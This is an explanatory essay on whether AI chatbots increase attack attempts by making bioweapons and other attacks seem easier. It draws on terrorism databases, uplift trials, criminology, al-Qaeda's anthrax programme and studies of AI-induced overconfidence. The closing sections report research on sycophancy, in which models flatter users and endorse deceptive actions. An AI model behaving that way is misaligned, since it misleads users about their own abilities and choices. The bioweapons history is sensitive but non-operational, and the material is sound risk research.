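# Does AI lead more people to attempt attacks by making them seem easier?

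## Two ways AI could increase attacks: more attempts or more success

People can use AI to do deliberate harm, such as by breaking into computer networks, planning a bombing or working out how to make a chemical or biological weapon. Researchers studying this misuse have mostly asked how much AI helps people who have already decided to attack. AI could also change how many people decide to attack. A chatbot that explains almost any subject may make an attack seem manageable to people who would once have dismissed the idea, and some of them may then try.

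A few terms keep the two effects apart. An *attempt* is a sustained effort to carry out an attack or build a weapon, something beyond talk or idle searching. The *attempt rate* is the number of attempts per year, or per million people per year. The *success rate* is the probability that one attempt achieves the harm intended. A *barrier* is anything that makes an attempt fail or stop, such as missing skill, controlled materials or police attention. *Uplift* is the increase in what a person can achieve with AI compared with other tools, which usually means compared with the internet. One multiplication connects them:

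*expected successful attacks per year = attempts per year × success rate*

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty people a year attempt some kind of attack and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. That gives 0.2 expected successes a year, or one every five years. If AI doubled either the number of attempts or the success rate and left the other unchanged, the expected rate would rise to one success every two and a half years. People disagree about how AI affects each factor. It may well change both at once, since people attracted because the attack looks easier could be less able than those who would have tried anyway, and so lower the average success rate.

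### The argument from barriers

Sceptics argue that AI changes little because lack of information was never the main obstacle for attackers. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs hands-on laboratory skill, a working laboratory and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, and must work for months without attracting police attention. These barriers stop nearly everyone, and a chatbot that explains the theory does not remove them.

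The historical record fits this view. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a database that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles from public sources. It covers the pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons by non-state groups and individuals, mostly for ideological reasons. The agents used in these attacks are known to have killed 546 people between 1990 and 2024. Only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks involved a biological agent, and the database records no attack or attempt since 2011 with a biological agent other than a toxin (a poison that a living thing produces). The perpetrators generally had little skill or experience in chemistry or biology.

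In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) applied the barrier argument to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and reviewed the experiments available at the time. In one, the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, giving some the internet and others the internet plus a language model, and found no significant difference in how well the plans scored. OpenAI's study of 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, also found no statistically significant advantage from using AI. Peppin and colleagues added that even with good information, an attacker would still face "formidable barriers" in equipment, materials and laboratory technique. Some estimates put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at 30,000 worldwide. They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk and left the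 question open for later ones. Those models are now long out of date, but the point about equipment and technique does not depend on them.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a news article from early 2026, presents a newer version of the case along with the opposing view. It reports a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices (people without training in the relevant skills) five tasks in a biology laboratory. Some had a language model from mid-2025 and the others had only the internet. Between 5 and 7% of each group finished the three core tasks, the model made no significant difference, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. The article also notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most of the biosecurity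 experts interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

The laboratory trial is evidence about the success rate, and only for the AI available at the time. The figure for doctorates is relevant to the attempt rate. If so many people already have the training and almost none of them attack, a lack of skill cannot be the only thing limiting the number of attempts, and spreading the skill more widely might produce few new attackers.

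### How many people try

In every experiment in this literature, researchers tell the participants what to do. The experiments can therefore measure whether AI improves participants' plans or laboratory work, but not whether AI would have led any of them to begin. Peppin and colleagues likewise describe a "biorisk chain" that starts with an actor who already has a harmful intention. Even if every link of their argument is right and nearly all attempts fail, their argument would not establish whether to expect five attempts a year or five hundred.

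Technical difficulty may both discourage people from attempting attacks and defeat those who try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives the usual explanation for why no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, which is that the task is technically hard and "thus in part, rarely attempted". On that account, AI that made the work look easier without making it any easier would discourage fewer people, but those who tried would face the same technical barriers.

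The expectation that AI would bring in new attackers predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) forecast that, for many familiar attacks, AI would increase the number of people able to carry them out, the rate at which they could do so and the range of targets worth attacking. The paper's reasoning was that AI can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, so more people could afford attacks that used to require skilled labour. AI is also easy to copy, so people who could already attack could do it more often. The main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a friend or colleague and writes a message tailored to one victim. Finding the victim, researching their contacts and writing something plausible all take skilled work. If software does part of that work, more people can attempt the fraud, perhaps without even speaking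 the victim's language.

The 2018 report treated willingness to attack separately. It argued that an attacker who expects to stay anonymous and never has to face the victim may feel less fear and less empathy, and so be readier to act. Its evidence was that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This is thin support, because it could equally suggest that even great distance does little to make killing easier to bear. Neither this argument about how attackers feel nor the one about what they can actually do quite covers the person who tries because AI makes the attack *seem* easy.

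Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a co-author of the 2018 report, came closer in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. A person capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a promising career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill large numbers of strangers. The "disturbed loner" who does want to usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will supply them, so that far more people will have both the motive and the ability.

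If he is right, the 10,000 doctorates a year are much less reassuring. People who complete a doctorate in biology rarely go on to attempt mass murder, but we can't infer from this how many people who already want to commit mass murder would turn to biology if they no longer needed the doctorate.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict a negative correlation between ability and the motive to kill. Amodei attributes this to selection in a footnote. Where an attack demands high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, whatever the pattern among everyone who might have wanted to attempt it. He predicts that without the ability requirement, a substantial number of less able people with the motive to kill would start trying, as already happens with crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings. His point about selection is sound, but his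 prediction rests on a loose analogy. A shooting does not require long technical training, whereas Amodei himself expects an AI-guided biological weapon to take weeks or months of work.

He also disputes the barrier argument directly. He says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That fits poorly with the Active Site trial, which used models of about the same date, though the two may not have measured the same tasks. So even the success rate, the factor that people have studied most, is in dispute.

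David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". He answered that most people do not want to do it and are busy with other things, and that the few who do want to seldom have the expertise and resources a biological weapon requires. The first reason is grounds to doubt that AI will change much, since a chatbot's skill in biology does not make anyone want to kill. Amodei's worry concerns the second reason. It is hard to tell from history how much each reason matters. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted in the same article that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, too few to show whether missing knowledge or something else has held people back.

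### What counts as an attempt

Measuring whether attempts are rising requires a definition of an attempt, and the sources define it differently. In his risk model, Righetti counts anyone who puts at least a month of effort in one year into turning a virus into a weapon. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, count only novices who try for more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm. They define novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so their figure would exclude a trained virologist who worked on a weapon for a year.

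Databases of real cases count a wider range of activity. In War on the Rocks in 2014, START researchers wrote that their "plot/pursuit" category ran from a group discussing the possibility of such a weapon to a failed effort to acquire one. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* held 517 events from 1990 to 2016, including plots and "proto-plots". The later database that Binder described has 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. In the rest, the plotters gave up or the authorities intervened before any attack.

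The choice of what counts as an attempt also changes the success rate. Binder reports 65 attacks in which the agent is known to have killed someone. If success means causing a death (a crude measure, since not every attacker means to kill), the success rate is about 23% when only the 284 attacks count as attempts and about 11% when all 593 events do. Multiplying attempts by the success rate gives 65 either way. But multiplying a broad count of attempts from one source by a success rate from another source that left out the early failures overestimates the number of successful attacks.

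If someone works on a toxin for three weeks with a chatbot's help and then loses interest, Clymer and colleagues would count an attempt. Righetti would not, even if the person had been working on a virus. START would record the case only if it became public, and many such cases probably never do. For ricin, a poison from castor beans, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists he consulted felt strongly that more than ten people intend to use it every year. A count for a single weapon can also rise through *substitution*, when someone who would have attacked anyway uses a poison instead of a gun, which matters to the victims but does not increase the number of attackers.

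### Judging, starting and not giving up

A person with a vague wish to do harm must go through three steps before their actions would count as an attempt in any of these sources, and AI may not affect the steps equally. First, they must judge that the attack is feasible. This depends on *perceived difficulty*, how hard they believe the task to be, and that belief may be badly wrong. The second step is *entry*, the move from wanting to do harm to starting work. The third is *persistence*, how long they keep going before giving up.

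Amodei says the best objection to his own argument is that people may not start an attack, or may not persist with it. A lone actor, someone who plans and attacks without an organisation, may know that AI could help with a biological weapon and still not want one, because it might infect its maker, is hard to aim at chosen people, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent men. Amodei adds that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months. He also notes that types of murder seem to spread by imitation. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common afterwards, with no new technology to explain the change. This is evidence against any simple theory that people attack in whatever way has become easiest.

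Amodei nevertheless thinks it unwise to rely on such habits. Motives can change, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been willing to prepare for a long time. He thinks biological attacks probably won't begin as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people and several years. His judgement is about very rare people, and he doesn't estimate how many there are.

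Persistence also affects the count of attempts. A person who gives up after four days has made no attempt by the two-week or the one-month standard. If a chatbot keeps that person working for another month, by clearing up a confusion or by being encouraging, the attempt rate goes up even though nobody new has decided to attack.

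## How perceived difficulty affects who tries

A person who wants to do harm has to decide whether a particular attack is worth the trouble. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to commit a crime much as they make other choices, by comparing what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed a less mathematical version in the 1980s, the rational-choice perspective. They treated offenders as people with purposes, who weigh effort, risk and reward even if they do it quickly and badly. Reduced to a formula, a person starts when

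*believed chance of success × value of success > effort + expected punishment*

The value of success is what the attack would be worth to that person. Expected punishment is the likelihood of getting caught multiplied by how much the penalty would hurt. These are all the person's own estimates. Perceived difficulty affects the decision in two ways, because someone who thinks a task is hard expects to work longer and to fail more often.

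Suppose someone believes that a weapon would take a year to build and have a 1% chance of working. Leaving punishment aside for now, they will start only if 1% of the value of success exceeds 12 months of work, which means success must be worth more than 1,200 months, or 100 years, of their labour. Hardly anyone would value success that highly. If the same person comes to believe that the project would take three months and have a 20% chance of working, success need only be worth more than 15 months of labour. This threshold is lower by a factor of 80, with a factor of 20 coming from the better odds and a factor of 4 from the shorter time.

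Fear of punishment reduces the effect. If the person treats expected punishment as equal to ten months' work in both cases, the threshold falls from 2,200 months to 65, a factor of about 34.

The number of new attempts depends on how many people place a value on success that lies between the old threshold and the new one. There may be very few of them, so an eightyfold fall in the threshold need not bring eighty times as many attempts. The *elasticity of attempts* measures this response as the percentage rise in attempts for each 1% rise in the success rate that people expect. With an elasticity of 0.5, a rise in the expected success rate from 1% to 1.1%, which is a 10% relative rise, would bring 5% more attempts. The formula does not give the elasticity, but it does imply that the true success rate does not affect the decision to start.

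Psychologists have reached a similar view. In Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, what they think other people expect of them, and how far they believe they are able to do it. In 2001, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner pooled 185 studies of the theory and found that the three factors together accounted for 39% of the variation in people's intentions, while the theory as a whole accounted for 27% of the variation in what they did. Adding belief in one's own ability to the other two factors explained about 6 percentage points more of the variation in intentions. So this belief matters, but the figure is modest and comes mostly from research on ordinary behaviour such as exercise and diet. It is also a correlation, which may arise because people who already want to do something talk themselves into thinking they can.

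### Motorcycle helmets and theft

Criminologists have stronger evidence, from cases in which an offence suddenly became harder to commit. West Germany made helmets compulsory on powerful motorcycles in 1976 and on less powerful ones in 1978, but riders who ignored the rule faced no penalty until August 1980, when on-the-spot fines began. The law was meant to reduce road deaths, but *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) found that the fines also reduced theft. The unenforced rules had no visible effect on the number of thefts per 1,000 registered motorcycles. After 1980 that rate began to fall, and by 1986 it was down by more than 60%. All other forms of theft rose by 21% over the same years, so the fall was not part of a general decline in theft.

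A thief who came across a tempting motorcycle now needed to be carrying a helmet, since people would quickly notice a rider without one. Anyone who planned ahead could get round this small obstacle. Mayhew and colleagues assumed that professional thieves did so, and that the fall in thefts was mainly among people who took motorcycles for a joyride or to get home late at night.

Many criminologists at the time would have expected those people to steal something else. They thought crime came from deeper personal or social problems, which would lead people to commit other crimes if the authorities blocked one kind. Mayhew and colleagues tested this by looking at thefts of cars and bicycles, which they judged would serve the same purposes with similar effort and risk. There were about 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts in 1986 than in 1980. Car thefts rose by only 6,000, roughly as much as they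 had risen in the seven years before the fines. Bicycle thefts jumped in 1981 and 1982, by more than thieves switching from motorcycles could account for, and then fell to well over 50,000 below the 1980 level. The bicycle figures are less reliable, because household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983 and some owners may have stopped reporting thefts.

Offenders sometimes switch to easier targets when one becomes harder. After new cars in Britain began to come with steering locks in 1971, thefts of older cars without them went up. But according to Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994), the locks held down car theft for nearly thirty years in Britain and America and nearly forty in Germany. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that offenders are most likely to switch when another offence serves the same purpose without much more effort or risk.

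Mayhew and colleagues also point to a case in which people had a much stronger motive than bored teenagers do. When Britain removed the poison from its domestic gas supply, the number of suicides fell substantially, which means that many people who would have used gas did not find another method.

A more serious limitation for the question about AI is that the German study tested only the effect of making a crime harder. A helmet law discourages people who would otherwise have stolen a motorcycle. AI that made a weapon seem easier to make would have to attract people who are not attempting one now, and perhaps have never considered it. The formula treats the two changes as equal and opposite.

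### How al-Qaeda came to biological weapons

In one well-documented case, by contrast, people went from believing a weapon was easy to make to trying to make it. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna describe the case in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. After American-led forces entered Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, a doctor who later became the group's leader.

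Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they could be made simply, from easily available materials. He thought they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against. In the formula's terms, he had come to believe that the value of success was high and the effort low, though not trivial, since he recommended looking for a specialist while the group continued its own research.

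Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the enemy he had in mind may have been William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traces al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

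Neither event can have started al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. The group tried to buy uranium in late 1993 or early 1994, according to Dass in *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and was allegedly looking for nerve agents in Sudan at about the same time. If Zawahiri's account is right, American warnings led an already violent organisation to pursue one more kind of weapon, which is closer to an existing attacker changing weapons than to a new attacker emerging.

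The programme that followed began in May 1999 under the code name al-Zabadi, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. A founding member of al-Qaeda testified that an earlier uranium deal had involved $1.5 million. The small budget may mean that the leaders expected the work to be cheap, as the warnings had implied, or only that they did not want to risk much on it.

The group's first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist who worked for a Pakistani research council. He used his professional standing to make contacts in Europe, where he tried to obtain a dangerous strain of the anthrax bacterium. In letters to Zawahiri, he reported that he had failed, complained about money and asked for more. Zawahiri was unhappy with his results and attitude, and dropped him in 2000. A Southeast Asian ally of al-Qaeda then supplied Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical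 corps with a bachelor's degree from California. Sufaat worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He moved to Indonesia and asked an associate's relative who worked at a microbiology institute to help him start again. The man refused, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

Accounts differ on how far the two men got. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that they obtained anthrax strains but that the project had not produced a usable weapon. Pita and Gunaratna report that Ahmed never obtained a strain, and Dass that the invasion came before Sufaat could develop one capable of causing disease. About two and a half years after Zawahiri's message, al-Qaeda had achieved little in a project that its enemies had described as simple. The belief that it was simple seems to have helped start the work, but there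 is no sign that it made success more likely.

One message from one leader is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is unusually direct. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to give the Americans undeserved credit for the idea.

### Attention and the pandemic

Zawahiri's remark illustrates what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an *attention hazard*. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines this as a risk that arises merely from drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even when they are already public. An attacker who wants the most effective way to do harm has countless options to search through. A government that keeps talking about its fear of viruses shortens that search. Clumsy secrecy can do the same, since an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

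People have to think of an attack before they can decide whether it is worth attempting. The warnings of the 1990s drew attention to the weapons and also described them as easy to make, which al-Qaeda's experience suggests was badly exaggerated. Bostrom deliberately leaves false information out of his analysis. But al-Qaeda received the true part of the message (these weapons are terrible) together with the misleading part (anyone can make them), so we can't tell from its case which part mattered more.

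The COVID-19 pandemic nearly separated the effect of attention from the effect of perceived ease. It drew worldwide attention to the damage a virus can do, without suggesting that a biological weapon was easy to build. If attention alone were enough, terrorists' interest in biological weapons should have risen sharply.

The COVID-19 pandemic does not appear to have increased terrorist interest in biological weapons, as policymakers had feared. RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022) reviewed Islamic State and al-Qaeda statements about the pandemic and reports no such causal relationship. Early in the pandemic, al-Lami's *Jihadists see COVID-19 as an Opportunity* (2020) found that jihadists mostly regarded the disease as a divine punishment for unbelievers and a distraction for hostile armies. The Islamic State was the most vocal in urging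 its followers to take advantage by stepping up attacks.

Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek reached a similar conclusion about terrorists in general in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* (2022). They thought the pandemic might increase interest in biological weapons among apocalyptic cults and some far-right and environmental extremists. They thought most other groups were more likely to lose interest, because a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. These are expert estimates, and so few groups have ever seriously sought biological weapons that a modest change in interest would be hard to detect.

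Harmouch is less reassured. She notes that al-Qaeda did comment on how an "invisible enemy" had ruined economies and tied down armies. In September 2020, during the pandemic, a senior figure, Abu Muhammad al-Masri, wrote a book that urged jihadists to pursue chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and described the raw materials as "not difficult" to obtain. Al-Qaeda published it two years later. But Harmouch argues that the group's ambitions are as strong as they ever were, which does not show that the pandemic increased them.

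The pandemic is therefore evidence against the idea that attention alone leads people to pursue a weapon. It is weaker evidence that perceived ease is what was missing, because COVID-19 also gave terrorists a new reason to avoid biological weapons by showing them how hard a contagious disease is to control. That reason would not have applied to anthrax, the subject of Cohen's warning and of al-Qaeda's programme, because anthrax does not spread from person to person.

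### Simple plots, ideology and habit

Most terrorists choose easy methods, as we would expect if difficulty discourages people. Ackerman and his co-authors counted 38 events involving biological weapons among the more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen argues that terrorists stick with methods such as mass shootings because these methods are relatively easy, and that ramming a crowd with a vehicle takes little skill or preparation. He compares two lone attackers. Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher for the American government, killed five people with the anthrax letters of 2001. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Someone who only wanted to kill as many people as possible would have had little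 reason to prefer Ivins's method, even with his knowledge.

Lone actors who do use poisons or germs tend to use crude methods. Dass expects most future attacks with such weapons to be small and local, and to come from lone actors or independent cells.

Organisations make similar compromises. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and, at its height, could tax a population larger than New York's, yet its chemical weapons were mostly crude chlorine devices, along with some weak mustard gas. Its leaders clearly had no objection in principle to such weapons. RAND judges that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda are unlikely to pursue biological weapons "given the difficulties involved and easier alternatives". This is an outside assessment, and it would be stronger if it rested on statements by the groups' leaders giving difficulty as their reason.

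Records of attacks rarely show why people chose their methods. A man who opens fire in a nightclub may have worked out that a gun was his best option, or he may have wanted to use a gun from the start. Critics of the rational-choice account think the second explanation is usually right, and that ideology and habit shape how people attack far more than calculation does. A nationalist who wants to rule a territory has no use for a disease that would spread through it, however easy it might be to make. The waves of imitation that Amodei described are also evidence for this view.

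Defenders of the account can reply that ideology is already in the formula, as the value a person places on success. Someone for whom that value is zero or negative won't start however easy an attack becomes, while difficulty may be the main thing stopping someone for whom it is very high. In the 1970s a small group in Chicago called RISE sought biological weapons to kill off most of humanity and repopulate the earth with enlightened environmentalists, which they could not have done with guns. People with a fierce ideology can also be calculating. Dass describes al-Qaeda's reasoning about these weapons as rational and not apocalyptic. Its leaders wanted to deter the United States, match its power and retaliate. Habit may also be partly a result of ease, if terrorists keep using guns and vehicles because those methods keep working.

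If every motive counts as value, as in this reply, the formula can fit any choice after the fact, including a refusal to use an easy weapon, so it predicts nothing. Mayhew and colleagues avoided this problem by first working out which thefts should rise if thieves were switching, then checking the figures. A comparable prediction for terrorism would be that easier biological weapons attract apocalyptic and similarly extreme groups, but not nationalists or most others. Ackerman and his co-authors expect roughly that pattern, but there have been too few cases to test it. If they are right, a fall in perceived difficulty would affect only the few extremists who already want to cause more deaths than guns and bombs can.

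## How AI changes people's belief in what they can do

Al-Qaeda's leaders came to think that biological weapons were simple because their enemies kept implying it. Someone with a similar idea today could ask a chatbot, which would reply within seconds in orderly, confident prose unless its safeguards blocked the request. The reply might make the task easier or only make it seem easier, but the person's decision to start depends on how easy the task seems.

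If AI makes an attack easier and people know this, both the number of attempts and the success rate should rise. If AI leaves the real obstacles in place but falsely convinces people that they are gone, only the number of attempts should rise. AI may also be able to help a great deal without people realising. This adds no attempts for the time being, though a news story could quickly make people aware of it.

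In the 1991 paper *Technology Affordances*, the design researcher William Gaver distinguished affordances, the actions an object makes possible, from *false affordances*, the actions it only seems to make possible. Sitting is an affordance of a chair. If a door has a pull handle but only opens when pushed, pulling it open is a false affordance. A chatbot that can describe every stage of a laboratory procedure may seem to give the user the ability to carry out the procedure. If the user lacks the manual skill and equipment, that ability is a false affordance.

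To find out whether AI raises people's confidence more than their performance, researchers have to measure both, with and without AI. Few experiments do this. Many show only that people who use AI overrate themselves, which people without AI also do.

### Searching and watching

Psychologists found related illusions before chatbots existed. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked people to explain everyday things, such as how a zip works. They told some participants to look up the answers online and others not to. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had found no answer. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge.

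Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien studied physical skills in *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), a set of six experiments with 2,225 participants. People who repeatedly watched a video of someone performing a skill became more confident that they could do it too. In tests of throwing darts, moonwalking and playing a computer game, the extra watching did not improve their performance. Watching taught them which steps to take but not how the steps feel. People who had watched a juggler became less sure that they had improved after holding the pins, even without throwing them.

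Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, so this result seems more relevant to weapons. The novices in the Active Site trial often named YouTube as their most useful resource. They may have been right, since a video can teach a technique to someone who then practises it. But someone still deciding whether to begin has not yet tried the technique, and so may overestimate what they can do.

### Test scores with and without AI

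In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. Everyone in the experiment used AI, so the result doesn't show whether AI caused the overconfidence.

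A second experiment, with 452 participants, added a group without AI. The researchers promised participants a bonus for guessing their own scores accurately. Those with AI scored 13.3 on average and guessed 17.1, while those without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both groups overrated themselves by just under four questions. AI raised the average score by 3.6 and the average guess by 3.5, so people's belief in how well they did rose about as much as their performance.

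The number of new attempts depends on how much AI raises people's estimates of what they can do. Overconfidence that people already had before AI can't explain new attempts. A rise in the number of questions they expect to get right, such as from 14 to 17, could explain them, whether or not the new estimate is accurate.

The first experiment gives some reason to think that people overrate AI's help as well as their own ability. Before starting, participants predicted that they would answer 16.0 questions correctly with AI and 11.6 without it, a gain of about 4.3. Afterwards, they estimated the gain at 4.9. The actual gain was about 3.5, compared with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study. Participants therefore overstated the benefit by a little over a fifth before the task and by nearly 40% afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two groups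 were recruited years apart. The earlier prediction is more relevant here because it is the kind of belief that matters when people decide whether to attempt an attack.

Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI judged their own scores less accurately. The correlation was small, but it is evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI would correct the error.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found underconfidence rather than overconfidence. In the experiment, 704 people in five groups, one without AI, predicted their scores on a final test, and all five groups did better than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 of a question and the group with AI alone by 0.53, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. Whether people overestimate or underestimate their performance seems to depend heavily on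 the task.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

The clearest case of a false belief comes from experts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it.

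The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The sample was small, and the uncertainty range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also cautioned that the result might apply only to experienced people working on large projects they already knew well.

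These developers had done similar work for years, finished the tasks, and usually had colleagues review the results, yet they were still wrong about whether AI helped or hindered them. Someone considering a weapon has no such experience to compare with and will usually have finished nothing, so there is much less to correct a mistaken first impression.

By the end of 2025, the belief that AI speeds developers up may have become true. METR began a new trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without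 it. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

People may still misjudge the benefit. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared belief with measurement in the same people. So the best evidence that people misjudge AI's help comes from sixteen programmers using tools that are now well out of date.

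The sequence suggests one way forecasts about attacks could go wrong. If the tools improve fast enough, a person's belief about what they can do may be false when they start and come true while they are still working.

### From law-school questions to weapons

All of these experiments gave ordinary people lawful tasks involving logic puzzles, software, zips and darts. None of the participants wanted to hurt anyone or risked prison by misjudging their abilities. An attacker with a grievance may be more prone to wishful thinking than a paid volunteer, or more careful because so much is at stake. The experiments also asked people to rate themselves on tasks the researchers had chosen, but did not ask whether they would take up something new.

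The closest measurement for weapons comes from OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), which asked 100 people to rate the difficulty of research tasks. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet did not rate the tasks as significantly easier than those who had only the internet. This is mild evidence against the idea that AI makes such work look easier. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the participants were biology students and experts who gave their ratings after doing the work. They also rated separate research tasks, without any lab work, rather than the whole job of making and using a weapon.

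No published study seems to have measured how difficult people think an attack would be before and after they talk to a chatbot, let alone among people inclined to attack. In a cautious version, researchers could ask members of the public to estimate the time, money and chance of success for a lawful project that demands similar skills, give some of them a chatbot for an hour, and then ask everyone again. Comparing the estimates with novices' actual performance would show how much of any change was justified.

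### Fluent answers, flattery and bad ideas

If AI does create false beliefs, the way models answer is a likely reason. People normally notice that a subject is hard when they find contradictory sources or a paragraph they can't follow. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers weaken these signals, so people accept answers they might otherwise have checked, and novices are especially prone to this.

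In an experiment with 301 people by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews this experiment and describes another in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after they stopped working with the AI. A model that sounds sure of a plan might therefore make its user more confident in it too.

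Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether people judge their own performance more accurately when they can see a model's reasoning. They gave 559 people ten logic questions, chosen so that the models got only five right. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer and a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning before the answer. Participants in all three groups thought they had got about eight right. Their average scores were between 5.5 and 6.2, and were lowest in the group that saw the full reasoning. The summaries raised people's trust in the system without improving their scores. The full reasoning came from a different, smaller model, so the experiment can't show that length alone lowered the scores.

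Flattery could more directly change what people believe they can do. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it should not. It arises partly because developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users too much.

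*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, a flattering model made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trains on user approval has little commercial reason to make its models less flattering.

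Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made participants more certain of their political views and more inclined to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence. Thinking oneself clever might make a difficult project seem manageable, though it is much less specific than believing one could culture a pathogen.

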